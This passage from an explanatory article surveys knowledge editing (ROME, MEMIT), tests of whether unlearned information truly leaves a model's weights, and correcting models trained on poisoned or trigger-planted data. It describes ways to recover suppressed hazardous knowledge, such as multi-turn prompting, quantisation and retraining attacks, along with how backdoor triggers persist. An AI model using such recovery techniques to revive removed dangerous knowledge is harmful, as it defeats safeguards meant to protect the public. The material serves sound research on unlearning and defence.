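1. Run the model on several texts that mention France and average the patterns that enter W at that word. The average is the key, k\*.
2. Keep the weights fixed and adjust the block's output at "France" until the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The adjusted output is the new value, v\*.
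3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

The third step has an exact solution:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the value the edit needs and the value W currently gives. C is a matrix that records which directions the keys from ordinary text tend to take. The correction is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so it is a rank-one change.

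A small example shows what the formula does. Let each key have two numbers, and let the value be a single number that is positive for Paris and negative for Berlin. The store begins as W = (−2, −1):

| | France, key (1, 0) | Germany, key (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | −2 (Berlin, wrong) | −2 (Berlin, right) |
| Edit that ignores other keys, W = (3, −1) | +3 (Paris, right) | +1 (Paris, wrong) |
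| Edit that protects Germany's key, W = (3, −4.75) | +3 (Paris, right) | −2 (Berlin, right) |

The careless edit corrects the capital of France but also makes Paris the capital of Germany, because the two keys overlap. The matrix C steers the change away from keys that ordinary text uses often, which brings the edit closer to the last row. But keys of two numbers allow only two independent facts, so a third edit would have to disturb a stored fact. Real keys have thousands of numbers, but a large model also stores many facts.

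After the edit, a question about the capital of France produces a key close to k\*, and the block outputs a value that leads to "Paris". The prompt "Paris is the capital of" has a different subject, so it produces a key the edit did not target. The edit also does not change what the model has stored under "the French parliament".

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured this weakness in *MQuAKE*, using questions that combine several facts. Their main tests used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model released in 2021. After ROME edits, the model recalled 90.8% of the changed facts but correctly answered only 7.6% of the questions that depended on them. Before the edits, it had answered 43.4% of those questions correctly, judged by the original facts.

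### Rewriting many facts

Successive ROME edits can undo one another. Suppose that after the careless edit in the example, a developer corrects Germany in the same careless way. Germany returns to −2, but France falls from +3 to +1.2. The answer for France is still Paris, but further edits could reverse it.

MEMIT, which Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, calculates many edits together. It puts all the keys into a matrix K and the corresponding gaps, v − Wk, into a matrix R. The change is

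change in W = R Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

In this formula, a scaled version of C represents the existing knowledge to protect. The result balances reaching the new values against preserving the old ones, so individual edits may not be exact. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers instead of making it all in one matrix.

After 10,000 edits to GPT-J with MEMIT, the model rated the new answer more likely than the old one in 98.9% of cases. With ROME, it did so in 50.2%, no better than chance. MEMIT's edits also affected nearby facts. On prompts about similar subjects, where the answers should not have changed, the model favoured the right answer 83.5% of the time before the edits and 73.7% after.

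Storing edits more reliably did not make the model better at using them. Zhong and colleagues found that a model edited with MEMIT recalled 97.4% of the changed facts but correctly answered only 8.1% of the questions that combined facts. They tested an old, small model, and newer editing methods may do better. Still, Tian and Rizoiu found a similar pattern when they retrained models on the true capitals.

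## Is unlearned information gone or only hidden?

Developers usually judge unlearning by a model's answers, but the answers can change while the weights still hold the information. To tell whether it is gone, researchers need a definition of removal and a way to look for anything that remains.

### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that the answer had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose that every training document had given 1949 instead. If unlearning has removed the year, the final weights should look the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. If Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, the condition is

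I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If both years were equally likely beforehand, it ranges from zero, when the weights reveal nothing about which year is right, to one bit, when they reveal the right year with certainty. If someone who inspects the weights can name the right year 90% of the time, the weights must hold at least 0.53 bits. The definition covers only answers that no one could work out from general knowledge.

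The test for the Berlin model is whether its weights would differ if the false pages had named Marseille instead. An overcorrected model also fails this test, because its unusually low probability for Berlin reveals which city the pages named.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so researchers try to extract the unlearned information instead. If they succeed, the information was still there, but a failed attempt doesn't prove it is gone, because a better one might have found it.

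### Why asking the model is not enough

After unlearning, a model can fail a question and then answer it correctly on a second try. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn WMDP's multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. After unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO, the model scored about 25%, the same as guessing. They then told it which of its answers were wrong and had it choose from the three remaining options. It got 60–68% right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

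Asking the model to reconsider, with no hint that it was wrong, raised its accuracy to 41–53%. Earlier conversation, even about sociology, also brought back some of the knowledge.

RMU, which pushes internal activity towards a random direction, seemed to work better. The model's accuracy stayed at 27% when it reconsidered, and it got only 37% right when choosing from the remaining options. But it changed its answer only 18% of the time after being told it was wrong, whereas the original model almost always did. Pan and Wang suggest that the model had become rigid on this subject and had not necessarily lost the knowledge.

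Indirect questions can also reveal knowledge that direct ones miss. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, wrote questions that use a forgotten fact without stating it. For example, if a model has unlearned that a man called Louis Joseph was a French citizen, they might ask on which continent he held citizenship. Other questions required the model to eliminate alternatives, recognise a person under another name, or reason backwards from a false consequence. The researchers tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

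After NPO, the smallest model kept 28% of its original accuracy on direct questions, but 69% on questions it could answer by elimination and 73% on questions that required backward reasoning. With some other methods, elimination questions were among the easiest to suppress. A developer therefore can't rely on one kind of indirect question to find everything that remains.

Qian and colleagues also tried to recover answers without giving the models new information. One method was quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits and is commonly used to reduce the computing resources models need. In the smallest model, it restored 82–89% of the answers lost to gradient ascent or NPO. Unlearning often changes weights by less than the rounding step, so the weights can round to the same values as they would have without it.

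Answers to questions with several steps were often easier to recover than answers to direct ones. Chance may explain part of this, since a question about a continent has few possible answers. Some questions may also contain unintended clues, because a language model wrote them and other models checked them.

Probes, which read a model's internal activity, can't reliably show whether knowledge is gone either. Deeb and Roger note that probes perform poorly on models treated with RMU, even though suitable prompts can still draw out the supposedly lost knowledge.

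### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Retraining is a stronger test, but it must not teach the model the answers again. Deeb and Roger solve this problem with facts that are independent of one another:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from the others, and divide them at random into two groups, T and V.
2. Make the model unlearn both groups.
3. Retrain it on T only.
4. Test it on V.

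Knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. If retraining on Pac-Man's release date and similar facts lets a model give the correct year, 1975, again, that year must still have been in its weights. This retraining can reverse a general habit of withholding answers, which also brings back facts that weren't in the retraining data.

They applied the test to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using three kinds of fact from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from the general exam MMLU, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. T contained 628 facts and V contained 157. The model unlearned plain sentences, but retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. The researchers compared gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and limited each method's damage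 to other knowledge to 5%. They measured the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V after retraining / accuracy of the original model on V after the same retraining

All three methods lowered accuracy at first, though training on wrong answers lowered it least. After retraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method and every kind of pretrained fact. A model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing among four options, so its recovery rate would not be zero. If the original model scored 70%, for instance, that rate would be 36%, still far below 88%.

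When the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, the model still recovered most of the years, so the need to protect other knowledge does not explain the failure.

The failure of training on wrong answers matters most for correcting errors, because truthful correction is the same method with the true and false answers swapped. If a model can retain the right year after training on wrong ones, it can presumably also retain a false capital after training on the right one. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment taught several conflicting wrong answers to each question, whereas truthful correction teaches one consistent answer.

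### Facts that a model learned late

Deeb and Roger got a different result for facts that the model had learned in a separate fine-tuning phase. They taught the model invented names with random birth years, then made it unlearn them. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. This is close to what complete removal would produce, since a model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. After RMU, however, the recovery rate was still high.

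An earlier version of the paper reported that the birthdays came back. A conference reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and the researchers found that a few names in their dataset had more than one birthday. After they fixed the dataset and reran the experiment, most of the information no longer returned after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. The findings for pretrained facts did not depend on this dataset.

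To check whether the test could detect hidden birthdays, the researchers taught birthdays to the first half of the network's layers and then unlearned them by changing only the second half, so the information had to remain in the first. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83%.

Errors that enter late may therefore be easier to remove. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, as Jain and colleagues' letter-counting experiments suggested. But the birthdays were also invented and unconnected to anything else the model knew, and the result comes from only one dataset. A false medical claim learned in fine-tuning might be harder to remove because it can become tied to other knowledge.

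*Rethinking Benign Relearning* shows that facts learned late in training can come back too. In its main experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model learned about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning and then unlearned ten of them. The researchers then retrained it on harmless questions. Questions asking for other authors' full names brought back the forgotten names after a few training steps. Questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces or occupations worked much less well, and in one case not at all, even though they could contain the forgotten names.

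The wording of the retraining examples thus mattered more than their subject. Unlearning with varied paraphrases of the forget set largely prevented the names from returning. Deeb and Roger's unlearning text also stated each fact in several ways, which might be one reason the birthdays in their study did not return.

It seems possible to remove an error learned in fine-tuning, but success depends on the method and the examples. The birthday results also give reason to doubt how researchers compare methods. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on fine-tuned facts may overestimate how well unlearning works on pretrained ones, and many of the published rankings come from TOFU, which tests fine-tuned facts.

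### How long a hidden lesson lasts

Ordinary fine-tuning can hide a lesson at first and eventually erase it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial language whose grammar they controlled. They pretrained models on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their own writing, but they could still interpret text that used those rules. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

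The two changes depend differently on the learning rate, η:

time until the behaviour stops ∝ 1/η

time until the internal representation fades ∝ 1/η²

At learning rate η, a consistent push moves a weight a distance proportional to η × t after t steps. Random noise partly cancels out, so it moves the weight only about η × √t. If a consistent push removes the behaviour and only noise erodes the hidden representation, cutting the learning rate to a tenth would make the behaviour last ten times as long and the representation a hundred times as long. This supports the earlier finding that gentle fine-tuning leaves old abilities easy to recover.

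Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in a model pretrained on two human languages and fine-tuned on one. Both experiments tracked whole grammars or languages, which may fade at a different rate from a single false fact. But they suggest that clean training can remove information if it continues long enough, well after any test of the model's answers would have stopped detecting it.

### The same outputs from different weights

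A model trained to imitate a reference model that has never seen the bad data may still retain information from that data, even if the imitation is perfect. Lee and colleagues pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on one billion tokens of English and one billion of Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference model's output probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero. They also trained a student model with random starting weights to match the same probabilities.

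The three models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. The researchers then trained all three on Korean for up to 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference model, while the fresh student learned it at about the reference model's speed. The result was the same for unlearning multiplication and division.

The bilingual model could produce the right outputs by adjusting its existing weights, so it did not have to lose its knowledge of Korean. The student started with no knowledge of Korean and had little need to learn any to copy the outputs. A model can therefore pass a comparison of its outputs with a reference model's while still holding the material it was meant to forget. Bourtoule and colleagues' definition of unlearning avoids this problem because it compares the models themselves, including their weights.

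### Distillation into a damaged copy

In practice, a developer has no reference model to imitate, but can unlearn the error first and then distil the resulting model (the teacher) by training another model (the student) to reproduce its outputs. Lee and colleagues found that this made relearning much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as for a model that had never seen the data. The student learns from the teacher's predictions instead of the original text, so it does not learn the error from a false page unless the teacher still predicts it. This also means that the student can learn the error if the teacher still makes it in some wordings.

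Training a student from random weights is expensive. To reduce the cost, the researchers started from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

α controls how much of the old model to destroy, and β controls the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and receives noise about 6% as large as the starting weights of a new network. Setting both to 1 replaces the old weights with those of a new, untrained network. The researchers then distilled the unlearned model into the damaged copy, usually until the copy regained at least 95% of that model's performance on the material to keep.

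Damaging the model more made relearning slower, but the damage took more training to repair. The size of the noise mattered less. At the method's strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained without the unwanted data, and the process took 60–80% as much computation as retraining. Developers also needed to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires them to check all of it.

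These figures come from the 100-million-parameter models. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to forget WMDP knowledge, the method again slowed relearning, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues attribute this weaker result to too little distillation, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's original training corpus. Even if the savings held for large models, the method would cost more than half as much as a new training run, which is a lot for correcting a few false facts. It makes more sense for developers who already plan to distil a model into a cheaper one.

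### Unlearning that better survives retraining

Newer methods try to achieve lasting changes without rebuilding the model. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, argue that ordinary unlearning changes the wrong parts of a model's internal activity. Most of the variation in this activity lies along a few dominant directions that many texts share. Unlearning mainly shifts these directions, and retraining on almost any part of the forgotten material shifts them back. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive the share of a change that retraining reverses:

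share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance × retraining steps)

Here the variance is that of the original activity along a direction, and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 95% of the change along a dominant direction, it reverses only about 3% of the change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore leaves the dominant directions out of the unlearning loss. They combined it with an older technique, CIR, which removes dominant directions from the gradients.

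They tested both with Deeb and Roger's split between T and V, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The base method pushes the output of certain blocks in the network away from its original values. Immediately after unlearning, all three versions scored 20–33%. The table gives accuracy on V before unlearning and after retraining on T:

| Facts | Original model | Base method | With CIR | With CIR and MCU |
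|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 55.8% | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 58.8% | 29.7% | 26.4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 51.5% | 39.4% | 30.9% |

The scores in the last column are close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model's MMLU score fell by at most 1.3 points. CIR accounted for most of the improvement, and MCU alone helped only a little. The model learned these facts in pretraining, so the result improves considerably on the recovery rates of 2024.

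It does not prove that the facts are gone. The formula still predicts slow recovery along the minor directions, although Xiao and colleagues argue separately that even long retraining could not reliably rebuild the facts. Another technique, RepNoise, was designed to withstand retraining, but Deeb and Roger recovered the information by trying more learning rates and training for longer. They also warn that their test could miss facts hidden in separate parts of the network, because retraining on some would then not reveal the others.

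*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgotten information is harder to recover through retraining when unlearning updates each matrix of weights as a whole instead of adjusting every number separately. The researchers made models unlearn a tenth of a dataset, then retrained them on a tenth of the forgotten examples. They measured how much of the beginning of a forgotten answer each model needed to see before it could complete the rest. With the new updates, a model treated with the unlearning method NPO stayed close throughout retraining to a model that had never seen the forgotten data. Every other method they tested also resisted relearning better with these updates than with ordinary ones.

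Unlearning that resists recovery can also damage a model's other abilities. In tests by Qian and colleagues, a method called PALU removed 93.0% of a Llama model's accuracy on one set of facts and resisted most recovery attempts, but it halved the model's reasoning score. Another method, RMU, preserved almost all of the reasoning score but removed much less of the accuracy on the facts. None of the six methods combined thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and preserved reasoning.

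### What fast relearning proves

A model may quickly relearn something it no longer stores, because it kept other knowledge that makes relearning easier. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that learned one language and then switched to another. When they returned to the first, they reached 70% accuracy in 12.8% fewer steps than models that had started with a different language. The advantage shrank when the researchers replaced the earliest layers, which process sounds before the model identifies them as units of speech. The models had apparently kept only some familiarity with the first language's sounds.

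The same could be true of Lee and colleagues' bilingual model. It clearly differed from the reference model, but we can't tell from its relearning speed alone whether it had kept whole Korean phrases or only general features of the script. Deeb and Roger similarly criticize tests that count retraining steps, because without a baseline nobody can tell whether 50 steps is fast enough to indicate hidden knowledge. A model that never learned the material can serve as the baseline, but developers of large models rarely have one.

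Deeb and Roger's own test is less open to this objection, because general familiarity with history would not supply the exact year Juan Carlos became king. However, the test needs many independent facts, so it is hard to apply to a skill such as programming, whose parts depend on one another, or to a single false belief, which cannot be divided between T and V.

### Whether a false belief needs to be removed

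Removing a false belief may also be unnecessary. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may depend only on making information hard enough to reach. Their main concern is dangerous knowledge, which some people will work hard to recover. Hardly anyone has a reason to make a chatbot say "Berlin" again, so suppression could be enough if it works in the situations where people use the model. It may not be enough for a planted trigger, because whoever planted it may well try to revive it.

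But a suppressed belief can return without anyone trying to revive it. This might happen when a user asks the model to reconsider its answer, or when a developer rounds its weights to save money or fine-tunes it on sentences that happen to resemble the old error. A developer who relies on suppression would need to repeat the tests after every such change. Most of the experiments here suppressed knowledge without teaching a consistent replacement. A correction might last longer if the model learns another answer to give, such as "Paris", but none of them tested this.

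## Can unlearning restore right answers when only some bad data is known?

Most unlearning experiments start with a complete list of what the model should forget, but a developer who wants to correct an error rarely has such a list. If users report that a chatbot calls Berlin the capital of France, the developer may find some of the pages it learned this from, but probably not all. The goal is also different, because the model should answer "Paris" rather than just stop saying "Berlin".

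### Correcting errors and deleting private data

Goel and colleagues call this problem corrective unlearning and contrast it with unlearning for privacy, where people ask a company to delete known records. Deleting accurate private data usually makes a model slightly worse, and some methods deliberately push its answers towards random guesses. Corrective unlearning should improve the model by removing wrong data, and guessing randomly about a mislabelled cat would usually still give the wrong answer.

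Retraining without the listed records is the ideal result when the goal of unlearning is privacy, and the only objection is the computing power it takes. But even retraining can fail to correct a model's wrong answers, because the bad examples that nobody has found are still in the training data. More computing power doesn't solve this, so a successful method has to use the known bad examples to counteract the unknown ones.

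Goel and colleagues assume that developers inspect a random sample of the training data, so the bad examples they find are typical of the rest. They judge a method by two scores. *Corrected accuracy* is the share of right answers on new inputs of the kind that the bad data affected, such as images with a planted white patch. *Retained accuracy* is the share of right answers on everything else. They measured both with between 10% and 100% of the bad data identified.

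### Why finding 80% was not enough

The tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PCam, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes labelled by whether they contain cancer. The corruption was either the white-patch trigger or the label swap, which switched the labels of cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and of maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. Corrupted images made up 10% of the training data in the cat and dog test and 1% in the others.

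In CIFAR-10, the trigger patch was on 1% of the 50,000 training images, or 500. Retraining from scratch without the identified images brought no improvement when developers had found less than 80% of the 500. Finding 80%, which leaves 100 patched images in the data, was still not enough. The researchers saw similar trends when only 0.2% of the training data, or 100 images, had the patch to begin with. Souly and colleagues' language models also learned a trigger from a roughly fixed number of documents, regardless of how much clean text was in the training data.

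Retraining did better with the swapped labels, where corrected accuracy rose steadily as developers found more of them. Some arithmetic helps to explain the difference. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 cats, of which 2,500 carried the label "dog":

| Share of bad data found | Patched images left | Share of patched images that teach the error | Share of remaining cats labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 100% | 50% |
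| 50% | 250 | 100% | 33% |
| 80% | 100 | 100% | 17% |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0% |

Each swapped label that a developer removes raises the share of cat images with the correct label. Removing some patched images makes the trigger rarer, but the remaining ones link it to the wrong label just as consistently.

### Removing a trigger from a small sample

Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, restored the model's accuracy on images with the patch even when only 10% of the patched training images had been identified (50 images in CIFAR-10). But it also lowered retained accuracy by 8.94 percentage points on CIFAR-10, from 90.52%, and by 3.25 points on CIFAR-100. The other methods barely changed retained accuracy.

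Dampening did not help with the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues suggest that a trigger ties one visual feature to one label, so a few weights can hold most of the lesson. Some weights were about 800 times as important to the patched images as to the rest of the data. For the swapped labels, that ratio stayed below 200 for every weight, which suggests that the confusion was spread across many weights that the model also needed for other images.

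In *Potion* (2024), Schoepf and Foster, two of dampening's three creators, made the method less sensitive to outliers. Their version reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41% when developers knew only some of the bad data.

Dampening needs the original training data at least once. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) describes a correction for developers who no longer have that data but do have a small set of corrupted examples. It treats the corruption as a task that the model has learned, estimates the direction in which learning this task moves the weights, and subtracts it:

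corrected weights = current weights − λ × estimated corruption direction

Here λ sets the size of the correction. The paper reports success with both random label errors and triggers. But it finds that the direction partly overlaps with what the model learned from clean data, so a large correction could remove some useful knowledge too.

Correction is easier when there are only two possible answers, because ruling out one leaves the other. On PCam, where the labels are "cancer" and "no cancer", a method called SCRUB worked even when developers had found few of the bad images. SCRUB trains the model away from its original answers on the known bad images. With ten classes, ruling out one label still leaves nine candidates, and ruling out Berlin as the answer to a question still leaves every other city.

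Developers also need a way to choose a method's settings without knowing the right answers. Goel and colleagues averaged the model's overall accuracy with the share of known bad examples on which its answer had changed. This score rises by the same amount whether the model replaces a wrong label with the right one or with another wrong one.

### When the list is complete

Even a complete list of the bad data doesn't guarantee success. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving them every bad example and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The tests used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an old language model, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. No method reliably matched retraining without the bad data.

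Many of the bad examples were subtler than a white patch. Some were correctly labeled images with invisible pixel changes, which together made the classifier misjudge one particular picture. Others lowered its accuracy on all images. Continued training on clean data worked fairly well against the second kind. After 1,250 such images had reduced accuracy to 69.62%, ten more passes through clean data raised it to 86.69%, compared with 89.24% for retraining. But the same treatment typically left the targeted mistakes in place, so a model can regain overall accuracy and still make a specific error.

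Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for these failures. Bad examples seem to move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing their effect takes more training. They also seem to move the weights at right angles to the directions in which clean examples move them, so training on clean data does little to reverse the shift. The researchers confirmed both patterns in simple linear models, which doesn't prove that the patterns explain the failures in deep networks.

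They also devised a way to look for remaining traces of bad data without training a reference model. Before training, they added random noise to some of the examples and kept a record of it. Afterwards they calculated, for each example,

score = (g · noise) / (size of g × noise level)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, such as an image's pixels. If a model has never seen the noise, the scores average zero. If it has trained on the noise, they tend to be positive. By this test none of the eight methods had fully removed the examples from the image classifier, although most had done well on a standard test that looks for examples with a suspiciously low loss.

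### Getting a language model's facts back

The best evidence on whether unlearning can restore the truth after a model learns false facts comes from Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024), in *RESTOR*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that correctly answered 65.84% of questions about 50 famous people, based on 1,051 facts. They then trained it on 3,000 passages, each containing five false facts about one person, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States. Versions of the passages that also contained true facts about unrelated subjects generally did more damage.

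The researchers gave each unlearning method the false passages and some general web text, but no correct facts about the 50 people. They compared gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and a divergence method, which pushes the model's predictions on the false passages away from what they were before unlearning. The table gives accuracy on the questions:

| Unrelated facts in the passages | After false training | Gradient ascent | Divergence | NPO |
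|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.46% | 49.32% | 62.10% | 63.12% |
| Some | 49.35% | 32.73% | 41.80% | 62.80% |
| Most | 44.45% | 38.03% | 44.65% | 63.91% |

NPO brought accuracy close to its original level every time. Gradient ascent made the model forget, but it also made accuracy worse. In a version with nearly the largest number of unrelated facts, the researchers examined the questions that the original model had answered correctly and the falsely trained model had not. Gradient ascent restored the right answer to 21.3% of these questions and replaced the false answer with a different wrong one in 66.3%. The divergence method restored the right answer to 39.2%, and NPO to 73.4%. Gradient ascent also led the model to answer wrongly 32.1% of the questions it had still answered correctly after the false training, compared with 3.7% for NPO.

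The Berlin example suggests how a model can recover a fact without being taught it again. Suppose the model gives Berlin a probability of 90%, Paris 6% and all other cities combined 4%. If unlearning removes Berlin and doesn't change the relative odds of the other cities, Paris rises to 60%. NPO probably disturbs those odds less than gradient ascent does, because it pushes less hard against Berlin as Berlin becomes less likely.

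Overall accuracy makes NPO's restoration look more complete than it was. NPO reached 63.41% accuracy in the version examined above, but restored and surviving answers can account for at most about 59 percentage points of that. The rest must have come from questions the original model had answered wrongly.

Recovery also depended on how well the model had originally known the facts. Rezaei and colleagues found that the model usually recovered the kinds of facts it had known well, such as people's citizenship and languages, but mostly failed to recover causes of death and awards.

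The two weaker methods did much better when given only the false facts, without the unrelated true ones. In the same version, accuracy rose from 41.95% to 57.67% after the divergence method and from 35.29% to 47.51% after gradient ascent. Accuracy after NPO fell slightly, from 63.41% to 60.48%.

Every unlearning method failed against a less orderly kind of corruption. The researchers replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the famous people, so "John" might become "Mandela". Accuracy on questions about those five people fell from 67.28% to 30.86%. After unlearning, it was between 28.39% and 32.41%.

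NPO also succeeded under favourable conditions. The false passages were the last thing the model had learned, and the unlearning methods had access to all of them. Both the false training and the unlearning changed only a small set of added weights, so the original model's weights stayed intact. A falsehood learned early in pretraining would not be confined to separate weights in this way.

### Tracing an error to its source

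Developers can also try to complete the list of bad examples. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. Its best-known tool, the influence function, estimates how the loss on an answer would change if one training example counted slightly more:

influence ≈ −(gradient of the loss on the answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on the training example)

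Apart from H, this is the dot product that predicts how a training step on one example affects another. The Hessian, H, records how the gradient changes as the weights move, and its inverse adjusts for the same push moving the model further in some directions than in others. If the answer is the false "Berlin", a strongly negative value indicates that the document made that answer more likely.

H has an entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights, so researchers must approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss and that the change is small. A memorised example has a loss, and therefore a gradient, close to zero, so its influence can look small even if the model learned the error from it.

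Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-Influence*, found that two leading approximations, EK-FAC and TRAK, often failed to identify the bad images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their own method starts from one test image that the model is known to misclassify:

1. Calculate the influence of every training image on the wrong answer.
2. Give the test image a random label and blur, rotate or recolour it, then calculate the influences again.
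3. Repeat this with several different changes.
4. Flag the training images whose support for the answer drops sharply almost every time.

The changes break the link between the trigger and the wrong label, so bad images consistently lose their influence, while clean images show no such pattern. The repetition matters because bad images are so rare. One CIFAR-100 test had 125 among 50,000 images. A detector that found all 125 but wrongly flagged 1% of the clean images would flag about 500 clean ones, so only a fifth of the images it flagged would be bad.

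The effect of such false alarms depends on which method the developer uses next. Dampening and methods based on gradient ascent lost a lot of accuracy when the list contained many clean images. Retraining and continued training on the remaining data were not affected much, since losing a few hundred clean images does little harm.

Li and colleagues report that their method corrected errors best in all their tests, which covered three kinds of planted error in small photographs. The method needs the original training data and at least one known wrong answer, so it can't find an error that nobody has noticed. They tuned its thresholds on validation data, and a developer facing an unfamiliar error may have no suitable data for that.

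### Incomplete lists of facts

A developer who can't find the documents behind a language model's error may find it easier to list the false statements. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested what happens when such a list is incomplete. They taught a model ten facts about each of 20 invented authors and used gradient ascent to make it forget five of them. After 60 steps, the average probability of the correct answers fell from 0.995 to 0.312 for the listed facts and from 0.996 to 0.624 for the unlisted ones. It also fell to 0.658 for facts about other authors, so almost all of the decline in the unlisted facts was general damage to the model. The experiment concerned private information, but the same would presumably apply to errors.

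Making the list too long also causes problems. When the researchers added facts the model had never learned, the probability for the other authors fell to 0.412. To address this, they have the model list claims about a subject, ask it repeatedly for more detail, and keep only the claims it makes consistently. This can find stable false claims as well as true ones, but someone still has to decide which are false. It would probably miss a planted trigger, because nobody would supply the cue.

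*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) suggests adding facts to the unlearning list from which a model could work out the forgotten one. If the model is meant to forget that Berlin is Germany's capital, these might include where the parliament and the embassies are. To check that the benefit didn't come just from a longer list, the experimenters used 236 examples both with and without supporting facts on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The supporting facts improved the forgetting score for all five methods, most of all for NPO with a retain term, where it rose from 0.716 to 0.883. Performance on closely related knowledge fell for every method, from 0.924 to 0.891 for NPO with a retain term.

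A list of bad data can also be incomplete because it contains only a fragment of each document. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) gives the example of copyrighted books of which developers have only some paragraphs.

### Unlearning without keeping the bad data

Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, present a method called RELOAD that doesn't use the bad examples at all. When training ends, the developer saves the gradient of the total loss, which is one number per weight. Because the total loss is a sum over examples, subtraction gives the missing part:

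gradient on the bad data = saved gradient − gradient on the remaining data

RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent in this direction. It then resets the weights whose gradient on the bad data is smallest relative to the total gradient, on the reasoning that these weights already fit the bad data well. Finally, it trains the model on the remaining data until performance levels off.

The developer still has to know which examples to leave out of the remaining data. In one test, the researchers planted a trigger in CIFAR-10 with 100 images and identified as few as ten of them. RELOAD still restored high accuracy on images with the trigger. This is surprising because its last stage trains on data that includes the other 90 images, and no step looks for them. On CIFAR-100, another method corrected the trigger better but needed much more computation.

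Those corrections were to image classifiers. Newatia and colleagues also used RELOAD to make language models forget invented authors, which is deletion rather than correction. It worked when the models had to forget two of the 200 authors. When they had to forget 10 or 20, they did so but did not recover their general usefulness. The researchers suspect the repair stage had too little data, because limited computing power restricted it to at most 195 examples.

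## Is it better to keep errors out than to remove them later?

Unlearning tries to remove something unwanted that a model has already learned, but often leaves part of it in the weights. Developers can avoid that problem by filtering suspect text out of the training data. But they then have to identify the bad text before training, among hundreds of millions of documents.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

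Much of the evidence for filtering comes from work on dangerous knowledge, which is accurate but which developers don't want a model to have. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on data without text related to biological threats. They designed a filter with two steps:

1. Search every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Keep any document that contains fewer than two of these terms.
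2. Pass the rest to a small classifier, which estimates from the full text whether a document is hazardous. Remove those that score above a threshold.

More than 90% of documents passed the first step, so the slower classifier checked fewer than 10% of them. It used about 0.83% as much computation as the training.

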